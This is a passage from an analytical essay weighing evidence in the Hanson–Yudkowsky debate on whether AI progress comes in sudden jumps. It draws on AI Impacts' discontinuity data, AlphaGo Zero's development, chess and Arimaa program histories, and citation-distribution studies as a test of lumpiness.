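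The frequency of jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. AI Impacts called a measure a "feature" if it was desirable but not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship, and a "performance proxy" if it came close to the main purpose, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. The counts below include jumps from unclear trends.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
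|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Product features accounted for 32 of the 39 largest jumps, likely in part because a designer can push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, while the previous record Grace knew of was about one mile. But the gun had a small payload, needed frequent barrel replacements, and was accurate enough only to hit a city. Such a large jump is much harder to achieve in a measure that reflects most of what users want. Six performance trends are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are a better comparison for general AI ability than ship size is.

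Some famous inventions produced no jump in the broader trends they might be expected to change. American syphilis deaths fell a lot around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before many patients could have received it. The drug doesn't appear to have been much more effective than the previous treatment, although it was far less unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin as after it.

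Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress may follow. She described it as a quick observation that needed checking. The pattern may also partly reflect sparse data, which can make the start of an acceleration look like a jump.

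Because the researchers went looking for jumps, their sample is biased towards them, and AI Impacts treats its rates as at best a loose upper bound for similar trends. A weaker bias runs the other way, since the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest. They also relied on judgement to decide which departures were clear. Grace expected many small errors, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three entries. The yearly rate is the least reliable, because it depends heavily on how many ancient centuries with little data the count includes.

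### Image recognition and chess

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label pictures. In 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet helped start the boom in deep learning.

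AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in error rates. The lead is four years when measured by the logarithm of the error rate and six when measured by its reciprocal. AI Impacts considered these two measures more realistic because lowering an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than lowering it from 50% to 49%.

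AlexNet was a very large step when measured by its share of recent progress. It was three years ahead of the earlier trend, so it delivered about four years' worth of progress in one year. That trend consists of a single year's improvement, from 2010 to 2011, so AlexNet accounted for about four fifths of the fall in the best error rate between 2010 and 2012. Neither result deserves much weight, because two contests are far too few to establish a trend. But the example does show that a step well short of the ten-year threshold can still provide most of the progress over a short period.

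Chess gives firmer evidence because the record is much longer. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs on the Elo scale, which estimates a player's strength from game results. AI Impacts found that the best program's rating never jumped ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Progress was so steady that a 2008 rating only four years ahead of trend stood out to Grace.

These two cases cannot show that AI is smoother than other technology. Since 18 of the 38 trends had no jump, two trends picked at random would both lack one about 22% of the time. AI measures also tend to rise quickly, which makes a ten-year jump harder. The two cases do show that a system can be as important as AlexNet without counting as a discontinuity by the standard that AI Impacts applied to ships and bridges.

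### Families of algorithms

Computer science is a closer comparison for AI than ships or bridges are. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 algorithm families, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family is a set of methods for solving the same problem, such as sorting a list. The paper's main measure is how quickly the number of computing steps grows as the problem gets larger.

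A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes roughly n² steps for n items. Better methods take roughly n × log₂(n). For 100 items, they take about 660 steps instead of 10,000, which makes them about 15 times as fast. For a million items, they take about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, which makes them about 50,000 times as fast. The size of this advance therefore depends on the size of the problem, much as a patent's value depends on the size of its market.

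Sherry and Thompson found that about half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in quite new ways. Depending on the size of the problem, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

By this measure, progress in computer science was thus uneven even outside modern AI, and a few spectacular algorithms in machine learning would fit the pattern. But the measure gives more weight to large steps. It mostly leaves out changes that make a program, say, 20% faster on inputs of every size, though such changes are common and useful. The measure shows unevenness between problems, and a product that relies on many algorithms may improve more smoothly than any one of them. A language model is such a product, and its efficiency also depends on data and hardware.

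### What would make AI unusual

A few AI inventions could be worth more than all the others combined without making AI unusual. In the most uneven of Scherer and Harhoff's data sets, the top tenth accounted for 93% of the returns. AI would stand out by this measure only if returns were more uneven among AI patents or companies than among others of the same kind and age. Age matters because older inventions have had more time to outearn the rest.

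AI could stand out more if progress is measured by performance. Researchers could trace the gains in one kind of AI system to individual changes, as Hollander did for rayon. They would have to leave out the invention of the system's basic design, because the rayon records leave out the invention of the fibre. If a few changes produced well over half of the remaining gains, AI progress would be lumpier than progress in rayon manufacture.

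Using jumps to compare AI with other technologies would require many more trends than image recognition and chess. Suppose that a third of ordinary performance measures have a ten-year jump at some point, as two of AI Impacts' six did. If AI were no different, we would expect six or seven of 20 independent AI measures to have one, and 11 or more would have one by chance only about 4% of the time. Real AI measures are far from independent, since one new method can raise many scores at once, so a convincing result would need a larger excess or more varied measures. The measures would also have to cover periods of similar length, because a benchmark that lasts three years has far less time to show a jump than a record kept for a century.

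## AlphaGo Zero and other game-playing programs

Board games provide unusually good records of AI progress because programs can play one another and be rated on a common scale. Hanson and Yudkowsky's best-known test case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017. It had taught itself to play and was stronger than any earlier program. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his view, while Hanson thought one such program was little evidence either way.

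### How AlphaGo Zero worked

The original AlphaGo used two neural networks. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human experts, then improved it through games against itself. During a game, AlphaGo combined both networks with a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, focusing on the most promising ones. It also judged positions by quickly simulating the rest of the game.

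Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a simpler design in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Its only input was the position of the stones, and it did not learn from human games. Its search relied on the network's evaluations instead of quick simulated games.

The network started with random settings, so its first games were random too. Before each move the program simulated 1,600 lines of play, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

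error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of that result. In the second, π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network gave to each move, so the term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The last term penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ. The adjusted network then guided a stronger search, which produced better games to learn from. A new version replaced the previous best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them.

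Playing strength rose smoothly during training. In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training required a lot of hardware. Each move in training took about 0.4 seconds, and a game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about twelve years to play the 4.9 million training games. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run the equivalent of some 1,500 machines at once. It used another 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and 19 servers to adjust the network. The finished program played on just one machine with four TPUs, Google's own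 chips for neural networks.

Silver and colleagues rated all the versions on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning:

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Hardware for playing | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – | 176 GPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs | Yes |
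| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs | No |

AlphaGo Master already had the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind had first trained it on human games and kept some hand-designed features. The step from Lee to Master made up 55% of the rise in Elo rating from Fan to Zero, and the step from Master to Zero, which removed the human knowledge, made up 16%.

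Most of AlphaGo Zero's parts already existed. Programmers had used this kind of tree search for Go since 2006, and its residual network design came from image recognition. Programs had learned backgammon and checkers through self-play long before, and two Go programs that learned this way had reached a weak amateur level. Another team had trained a network for Atari video games to copy the results of a search, but had not used that network to improve the search. DeepMind's main new idea was to do both and repeat the cycle many times. It had already done part of this when it trained AlphaGo Lee's value network on several rounds of AlphaGo's own games.

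### Yudkowsky's case

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero contradicted Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge and specialised components. AlphaGo Zero did better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and one laboratory had built it from a few general parts.

Yudkowsky also emphasised that Go programs had gone in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. The programs had not redesigned themselves, so he concluded that foom-like gains did not even require self-improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise against itself. But he wrote that people have the same rules and board and still needed centuries to learn the game.

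One of DeepMind's experiments supports his point about human knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was playing better within 24 hours of training. Human games were therefore a poor substitute for self-play. They may still have been a useful starting point, since AlphaGo Master began with them and finished only 327 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero.

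The speed is weaker evidence than it seems, because human skill covers a fairly narrow range. In his March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage noted that hardware alone took the first AlphaGo from about 2,200 points, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. A program that improves at a steady rate can cross such a range quickly. Chess programs passed the best humans without any of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for.

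Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. It could equally mean that neither man's theory was much use for predicting progress in Go.

### Hanson's reply about simple tools

Hanson replied that month that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the many simple, general tools that computer science had produced. For instance, programs sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, a standard method for fitting trends to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. He expected researchers to find more such tools, but said that a small number of them had never been enough to come close to producing general intelligence.

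He accepted that architecture, the overall design of a system, can matter a lot in a simple tool. In his experience, though, people solve most problems with complex combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is harder than getting a few key tools right. He expected an AI able to do most jobs in the economy to need many tools in complex combination, because it would be such a broad system. A team that found the last missing tool would still not be far ahead of everyone else.

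Hanson had made a related argument in 2016, after the first AlphaGo. A single innovation can transform one firm's product, but it makes much less difference to a nation, whose growth averages over many firms. He argued that a Go program has about as narrow a range of abilities as an ordinary software product, for which large gains are not unusual, while general AI would need a range closer to a nation's. He asked those who disagreed to compile data on many software projects and show that AI programs had larger and more general gains than the rest.

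This reply is convincing on the narrow point that success at Go is poor evidence about an AI that can do most jobs. It also makes Hanson's view harder to test, because he can classify any impressive system as one more tool until a general one exists. He conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong, and suggested looking at how complex the broadest existing systems are. One reader who leaned towards his side proposed the more specific test of whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex.

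### The earthquake argument

Hanson's other reply, in the March 2018 blog post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, was statistical. He argued that one large advance such as AlphaGo Zero should not much change estimates of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur. He added that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

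A calculation shows how much stronger. Suppose a lump as large as AlphaGo Zero comes once every 50 years on average under Hanson's hypothesis, and once every 10 under Yudkowsky's. If lumps arrive randomly and independently, and m is the expected number in a given period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m). Over ten years, m is 0.2 under Hanson's hypothesis and 1 under Yudkowsky's.

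| Lumps in ten years | Chance if one comes per 50 years | Chance if one comes per 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 63% | 3.5 |
| At least two | 1.8% | 26% | 15 |

Someone who gave Yudkowsky's hypothesis a 10% chance beforehand should raise it to about 28% after seeing at least one lump, and to about 63% after at least two. Hanson is therefore right that a second lump would matter much more. But if these rates are reasonable, "shouldn't much change" is too strong, because a rise from 10% to 28% isn't negligible.

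The length of the period also matters. Hanson pointed out in 2017 that if a large attack is evidence that terrorism is getting worse, every quiet day is slight evidence that it isn't, so the whole record may favour neither conclusion. With the same two rates as before, exactly one lump in ten years favours the higher rate by 2.2 to 1, but exactly one in twenty years has a 27% chance at either rate, so it favours neither.

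Choosing the case after the fact weakens the evidence further. Nobody had named Go in advance as the field that would settle the dispute, and a sudden advance in speech recognition or translation could equally have been cited. If there were ten such fields, each with its own independent lumps at one of the two rates, the chance that at least one field would have a lump within ten years would be 86% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher one. The ratio would therefore fall from 3.5 to about 1.2. A fairer test would count the lumps in all ten fields, with about two expected at the lower rate and ten at the higher.

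The comparison with earthquakes is too favourable to Hanson in one respect. Seismologists have recorded so many earthquakes that one more can hardly change their estimates. Nobody has a comparable list of AI advances and their sizes, so a single large advance should count for more in AI than a single large earthquake does in seismology.

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he was happy to call AlphaGo a lump. He said it looked out of line with steady, equal progress by all teams, but in line with the lumps in computing over the last seventy years. He didn't list those earlier lumps or compare their sizes, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

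### Was AlphaGo above the trend?

When AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, Yudkowsky described the result as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. By rating alone, it was a large step. DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) rates Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui.

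Part of that gap comes from an out-of-date comparison. Brundage noted that DeepMind's charts left out the newest rival programs, which had also begun to use neural networks. Facebook's program had risen two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached an even higher rank in January 2016. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* dates the interest in such networks to late 2014, about a year before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

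Hardware explains much of the rest. The largest version of the first AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone used no GPUs. Brundage found no rival with more than about 36 CPUs, although the largest version of Facebook's program had 64 GPUs. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) also notes that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors.

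Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought that a program as strong as AlphaGo was about ten years away. But in 2011 another Go programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was a year too early. Progress then slowed for a time, so a forecast made in 2014 might have given a later date. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't clear whether it was ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort. Hanson mentioned a similar finding to AI Impacts, that AlphaGo was off trend when measured against the date but not when measured against the computing power devoted to Go.

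That defence works less well for the later versions. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and were more than 1,000 points stronger, so extra hardware during play cannot explain the gain. But OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, or about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero was therefore one of the most expensive programs of its time to train, and some of its strength came from spending that earlier Go programmers could not match.

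### Gains from each change

Hanson told AI Impacts that he could change his mind if researchers put the same effort into building systems with different architectures and compared the results. He said a better architecture that improved performance by 10% would hardly affect who was ahead, but a factor of 10 or 100 would be "a huge thing".

DeepMind had already run a similar test. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games from AlphaGo Zero. Changing to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Brundage's figures allow a rough estimate of how much hardware a 600-point gain would take. The first AlphaGo gained about 900 points from 280 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs, or about 110 points for each doubling of GPUs. At that rate, 600 points would take about 40 times as many GPUs.

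This estimate is crude, since the gain from each doubling probably shrinks as a program gets stronger. The networks also learned from games the finished program had produced, so the test does not show how much either change would have helped from the start. Even so, architecture made as big a difference in Go as Hanson had said would impress him. He could still reply that he had always expected architecture to matter this much for simple tools.

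Progress was more even in Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. A program beat the best human players in 2015, after its developer had raised its rating by about 400 points in a year. According to a reader of Hanson's blog who summarised the developer's paper, a couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added less. If "a few" means three or four, the two largest changes supplied 40% of the gain and the many small ones about a third. This progress was lumpier than that at DuPont's rayon plants, where minor changes produced about 80% of the savings, and close to the even split that Enos found in oil refining.

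Chess has the longest record of small improvements. Volunteers develop Stockfish, an open-source chess program, by testing each proposed change over thousands of games, and most of the changes they accept add a few rating points at most. By the developers' account, the version they released in January 2020 was 150 points stronger than the one from late 2016 that lost a match to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Later in 2020 they added a small neural network to judge positions, which the program had previously done with a hand-written formula. In their tests this change added roughly 90 points, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

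The network was clearly a large step by Stockfish's standards, and accounted for over a third of the combined gain of about 240 points. But it also fits Hanson's picture of innovation, because the technique came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the early networks learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions, which reflected years of small improvements.

Neural networks took some time to become useful in chess. Giraffe, a 2015 program that relied on one, was rated only 2,412, which *Performance Trends in AI* compares to ordinary chess programs of the late 1990s. Two years later, AlphaZero beat Stockfish after about a day of training. Progress in neural-network chess programs was therefore extremely fast, but much of it was catching up with the best existing programs.

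AlphaZero also had far more computing power than Stockfish. One reader of the MIRI essay estimated that it had about 5,000 times as much, and assumed that each doubling would be worth 20 points to Stockfish. The extra power would then have added about 240 points, slightly more than Stockfish needed to match AlphaZero's result. This is only a rough guess, because operations on such different chips are hard to compare and Stockfish could not have run on TPUs. The same reader thought the evidence was still barely consistent with chess programs needing no neural network, but Stockfish's gain in 2020 showed that they did benefit from one.

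Elo gains are not strictly comparable between games. Top chess programs draw most of their games, which makes a lead of 100 points harder to achieve than in Go, where draws are very rare. It is safer to compare the share of each program's total gain that came from its largest change. By that measure, progress was lumpier in Go than in chess or Arimaa. But DeepMind's figures cover four releases, while the other records list individual changes, which makes the steps in Go look bigger.

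### Whether a second lump followed

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero could count as the two lumps in a row that Hanson mentioned, but they look more like one large advance in several stages. AlphaGo Fan was over 1,200 points stronger than Crazy Stone, and the step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master was nearly as large. The odds of 15 to 1 assume that lumps arrive independently, but one team made these programs with one budget, and the later programs built on the earlier ones. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi shows how widely the same advance applied rather than adding a new one.

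Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed a more independent candidate in comments under the MIRI essay. He thought much of what Yudkowsky had written about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI had trained a simple, standard design with a great deal of computation and beaten many specialised programs without adapting the model to each task. A year later it got much better results, mainly by making the model bigger. Kokotajlo acknowledged that GPT-3 fell short of the best specialised systems on many tasks, but he thought it was far ahead on general performance without task-specific training. He later judged that its lead had lasted a year or two.

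GPT-3 is better evidence against Hanson's argument about complexity than AlphaGo Zero is. A single simple design could translate, answer questions and write passable prose, and later language models can do much more. This is the trend that Hanson's reader asked for in 2017, although products built on such models also contain much other software.

The advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is less convincing as a second large step. It came mostly from more computation and data, which OpenAI could have added in smaller steps, and Kokotajlo chose both the example and the measure after seeing the results. The GPT models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they relied on the accumulated human knowledge that Yudkowsky had praised AlphaGo Zero for discarding.

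## The proposed citation test

In March 2018, in the blog post where he compared AlphaGo Zero to one big earthquake, Hanson proposed a test that would cover a whole field at once. Yudkowsky had asked on Sam Harris's podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson replied that a second big lump could change his mind, and so could unusually unequal citations to recent papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

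### How the test works

Hanson assumed that larger advances draw more citations. If so, a field that depends on a few large advances should have a few papers with a great many citations and many papers with hardly any. He pointed to evidence that citations are concentrated to about the same degree in nearly all fields. Machine learning should therefore stand out if its progress is much lumpier than that of other research. He thought there were enough data to check this even if machine learning was the only lumpier field and had been so for only the previous five years.

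He predicted that recent machine-learning citations would not be much more unequal than those in most research fields through history. He didn't name a measure of inequality or say how big a difference would count. A reasonable standard would be to call machine learning unusual only if its inequality falls outside the range found in ordinary fields.

This test avoids two weaknesses of arguing from AlphaGo Zero. It counts every paper, including the many that hardly anyone noticed, so nobody picks the important ones after the fact. It also compares AI directly with other fields.

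### One curve for many fields

Hanson took his claim about other fields from a review of research on science by Fortunato and colleagues (2018), which had just appeared in the journal *Science*. Much of the evidence for the claim came from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which used the Web of Science database of journal articles to compare papers, most of them from 1999, in 14 fields.

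Raw citation counts differ greatly between fields. A paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Radicchi and his co-authors therefore divided each paper's citations, c, by the average for papers of the same field and year, c₀:

rescaled citation score = c ÷ c₀

The average aerospace paper had 5.65 citations, so one with 20 citations scored about 3.5. The average in developmental biology was 38.67, so a paper with 100 citations scored about 2.6. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average leaves the inequality within the field unchanged, but puts the fields on a common scale so that the shapes of their distributions can be compared.

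On that scale the curves for all 14 fields nearly coincided, and a lognormal distribution with σ² of 1.3 fitted them well. The average score is always 1, so σ² alone determines the curve. Estimates for single fields ranged from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology, which was the only clear outlier. The one computer-science category, "Computer Science, Cybernetics", had a σ² of 1.3, the same as the overall value.

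Radicchi and colleagues also ranked papers from all fields together and calculated the share of each field's papers that reached the top 20%. With raw citation counts, this share had a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points across fields. With rescaled scores, the standard deviation fell to 1.15 points, close to the 1.09 that chance alone would produce.

These results are less precise than the matching curves suggest. The estimate for mathematics was 1.3 with a standard error of 0.4, so the true value could easily have been 1.0 or 1.7. The computer-science category contained just 704 papers, all from 1999, long before the deep learning boom. It shows only that one small part of computing was once ordinary by this measure.

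### How unequal the curve is

A lognormal curve gives the Gini coefficient and the share of citations held by the top papers directly:

Gini = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

share of the top fraction q = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve lies below x, and z is the value that a fraction q of the curve lies above. When σ² is 1.3, σ is about 1.14, so the Gini coefficient is 2Φ(0.81) − 1, or 0.58. The share of the top 1% of papers (z = 2.33) is Φ(−1.19), or about 12%, and the share of the top 10% (z = 1.28) is Φ(−0.14), or about 44%.

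| σ² | Where it occurred | Gini | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Microbiology | 0.52 | 9% | 39% |
| 1.3 | All fields together | 0.58 | 12% | 44% |
| 1.8 | Anaesthesiology | 0.66 | 16% | 52% |

Real citation counts agree with this calculation. *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates* (Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues, 2010) counted the citations that 3.7 million articles received over five years. The most cited 9% to 10% of articles received about 44% of the citations. About 70% of articles had fewer citations than the average, close to the 72% that the lognormal curve predicts.

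The shape of the very top of the curve is less certain. Eom and Fortunato (2011), in *Characterizing and Modeling Citation Dynamics*, found that a kind of power law fitted citations to physics papers better than a lognormal did. Albarrán and colleagues could not rule out a power law at the top end of 140 of their 219 sub-fields, but on average the power law covered only the top 2% of articles, which received 13.5% of citations. A lognormal would give the top 2% about 18% of citations, so these results don't suggest a much heavier top end than the lognormal's.

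Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that citations are "not that lumpy", because the few most-cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of the total. That is true of individual papers. In the data of Radicchi and his co-authors, the most-cited astronomy paper of 1999 had 1,028 citations, about 0.6% of all citations to that year's astronomy papers. Hanson's claim is less true of the top tenth of papers, which has 44% of citations. If citations measure the size of advances, no single paper dominates ordinary research, but a tenth of the papers supply almost half of the progress.

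### A check on 184 fields

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the analysis with 184 fields instead of fourteen, counting ten years of citations to about 750,000 papers from 1999. A paper needed 2.36 times its field's average number of citations to be in the top 10% overall. If citations relative to the field's average followed the same distribution in every field, about 10% of each field's papers would pass that mark.

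In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, whereas chance would have produced only about 13 such fields. The lowest share was 7.0%, in crystallography, and the highest was 14.0%, in research on paper and wood. Fields with a high share in 1999 also tended to have had one in 1994 (correlation 0.69). Waltman and his co-authors concluded that many fields have similar curves but that the claim does not hold for all of science.

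Much of the disagreement came from uncited papers. Radicchi and his co-authors left these out and said that including them made no difference. Waltman and his co-authors included them. In petroleum and aerospace engineering, about two thirds of all papers were uncited. Without the uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields deviated by more than a tenth, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

This choice greatly affects Hanson's test. If a fraction u of papers has no citations and the rest have a Gini coefficient of G, the coefficient for all papers together is u + (1 − u)G. With G at 0.58, a field's Gini is 0.58 if every paper is cited and 0.86 if two thirds are uncited. A field with that many uncited papers might produce a lot of useless work, or its readers might be engineers who use papers without writing any of their own.

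The share of uncited papers has also fallen over time. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022), a review of citation research, reports that about 70% of articles from the 1920s went uncited for five years, compared with 10% to 30% of those from the 2000s. A comparison of machine learning with research "through history" would therefore make older fields look lumpier unless it treated uncited papers separately.

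The result also depends on how many years of citations researchers count. Waltman and colleagues found that the fields differed much more when they counted only the first three years than when they counted ten, while five years gave nearly the same result as ten. This is a problem for Hanson's suggestion that the latest five years of machine learning would be enough, because in March 2018 a paper from 2016 had had only about two years to collect citations and could look unusual merely because it was new. The comparison fields would need equally short counts, and even then the normal differences among them would be large.

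The 184-field check is also a weaker test of lumpiness than it appears. Suppose a field's citations are lognormal with σ² of 2.5, so its top 1% of papers hold 23% of citations, almost twice the usual share. With uncited papers excluded, the threshold for the top 10% was 2.25 times the average, and 9.6% of this field's papers would pass it. The field would count as normal because its few very highly cited papers raise the average, and with it the threshold. Anyone running Hanson's test should therefore estimate σ² or the top 1%'s share of citations instead of counting papers above a multiple of the average.

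In *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases* (2012), Radicchi and Castellano later looked for the adjustment that would make the curves of different fields match. Most fields needed little more than division by a constant, but some, such as agronomy, also needed every count raised to a power. Raising lognormal values to a power p multiplies σ by p, so citations in these fields are simply more or less unequal than in the rest. The powers changed little between publication years. Radicchi and Castellano called the original rescaling "not strictly correct" but a very good approximation.

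Hanson's premise holds in a weaker form, since most fields have similar citation patterns but some differ persistently. Waltman and colleagues suggested that these differences may be real, with a few highly influential papers mattering more in some fields than in others. This would help Hanson's test, because citations can reveal an unusually lumpy field only if citation patterns vary between fields.

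### Why the curves are alike

Fields could share a curve because their advances vary in size to about the same degree, or because scientists everywhere have similar citation habits. In the second case, we could learn little about progress from the curve.

One such habit is citing what others already cite. Suppose two papers are equally good, but by luck one has two citations and the other has one. If each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its current total, then after 300 more citations the first paper will have 202 on average and the second 101. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that this kind of process, which he called cumulative advantage, produces a very unequal distribution of citations even if no paper is better than any other.

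It is hard to tell from citation data how much of the inequality comes from cumulative advantage. Papers with many citations go on to collect more, but as Traag explains, the same pattern would appear if some papers were more useful and gained citations at a steadily higher rate. He does note some direct evidence of cumulative advantage from interviews, which show that scholars find literature by following the references in papers they have read.

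In *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, Golosovsky (2020) tried to separate the two causes. He followed almost 50,000 papers from 1984 in physics, mathematics and economics, and modelled two ways for a paper to gain a citation. An author may find the paper directly, by searching or browsing, or may copy the citation from another paper's reference list. Direct citations depend on the paper's "fitness", its appeal to readers, which is mostly fixed when it appears. He estimated that fitness was close to lognormally distributed in all three fields, with σ² between about 1.2 and 1.3. Copying differed between fields and mattered mainly for papers that already had many citations.

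If Golosovsky is right, cumulative advantage is not the main reason for the common curve. But fitness includes anything that attracts readers, such as the journal or the authors' reputation, so it isn't the same as the size of an advance. He also estimated fitness largely from early citations, so it can't serve as an independent check on citations. He thought the similarity between fields probably came from similar hierarchies among research teams, and he attributed the cut-off at the low end to similar editorial standards. One of Hanson's readers made the related point that nearly all citations come from the same kind of institution, academia.

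His model also predicts that the curves of different fields will match well for the first several years and then diverge among the most-cited papers. Waltman and his co-authors found the opposite for very short periods, but they studied the top tenth of papers in many fields with few citations, whereas Golosovsky's late differences concern the most-cited papers in three fields. Both problems affect Hanson's test, because very recent papers give unreliable results, and among older papers, the citation counts of the top ones, which matter most for lumpiness, partly reflect how each field copies references.

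Other studies have found the same shape in papers grouped by something other than field. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports roughly the same curve for universities and research institutes, although the quality of their work varies widely. *Individual and field citation distributions in 29 broad scientific fields* (2018) traces citation inequality within fields mainly to differences in how often each productive author's own papers are cited. Both results are consistent with citing habits shaping the curve, but they are equally consistent with most researchers, good or bad, producing many minor papers and a few important ones.

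### Size or rank

A more basic objection is that citations may depend on an advance's rank in its field rather than its size. Suppose two fields each produce three papers. The advances are worth 1, 2 and 3 units in the first field, and 1, 2 and 100 in the second. If scientists in both fields give 60 citations to the best paper, 30 to the next and 10 to the last, the citations will be identical, although progress in the second field is far lumpier.

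Hanson added this possibility to his post on 24 March. He conceded that, if it were true, fields could still differ greatly in lumpiness, since ranks have the same distribution everywhere. But he thought it would be a surprising coincidence, and he wanted clear evidence that the size of advances varies greatly between fields before accepting it.

Citations are unlikely to follow rank exactly, but a milder version of the problem is very plausible. An author who builds an entire paper on one earlier idea usually lists it once in the references, just like a minor result. Citation counts therefore measure how many papers refer to a work, and hardly reflect how much each paper relies on it. The largest advances may even lose citations as they become common knowledge. Traag gives the example of the Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept so familiar that authors can name it without citing the original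 paper.

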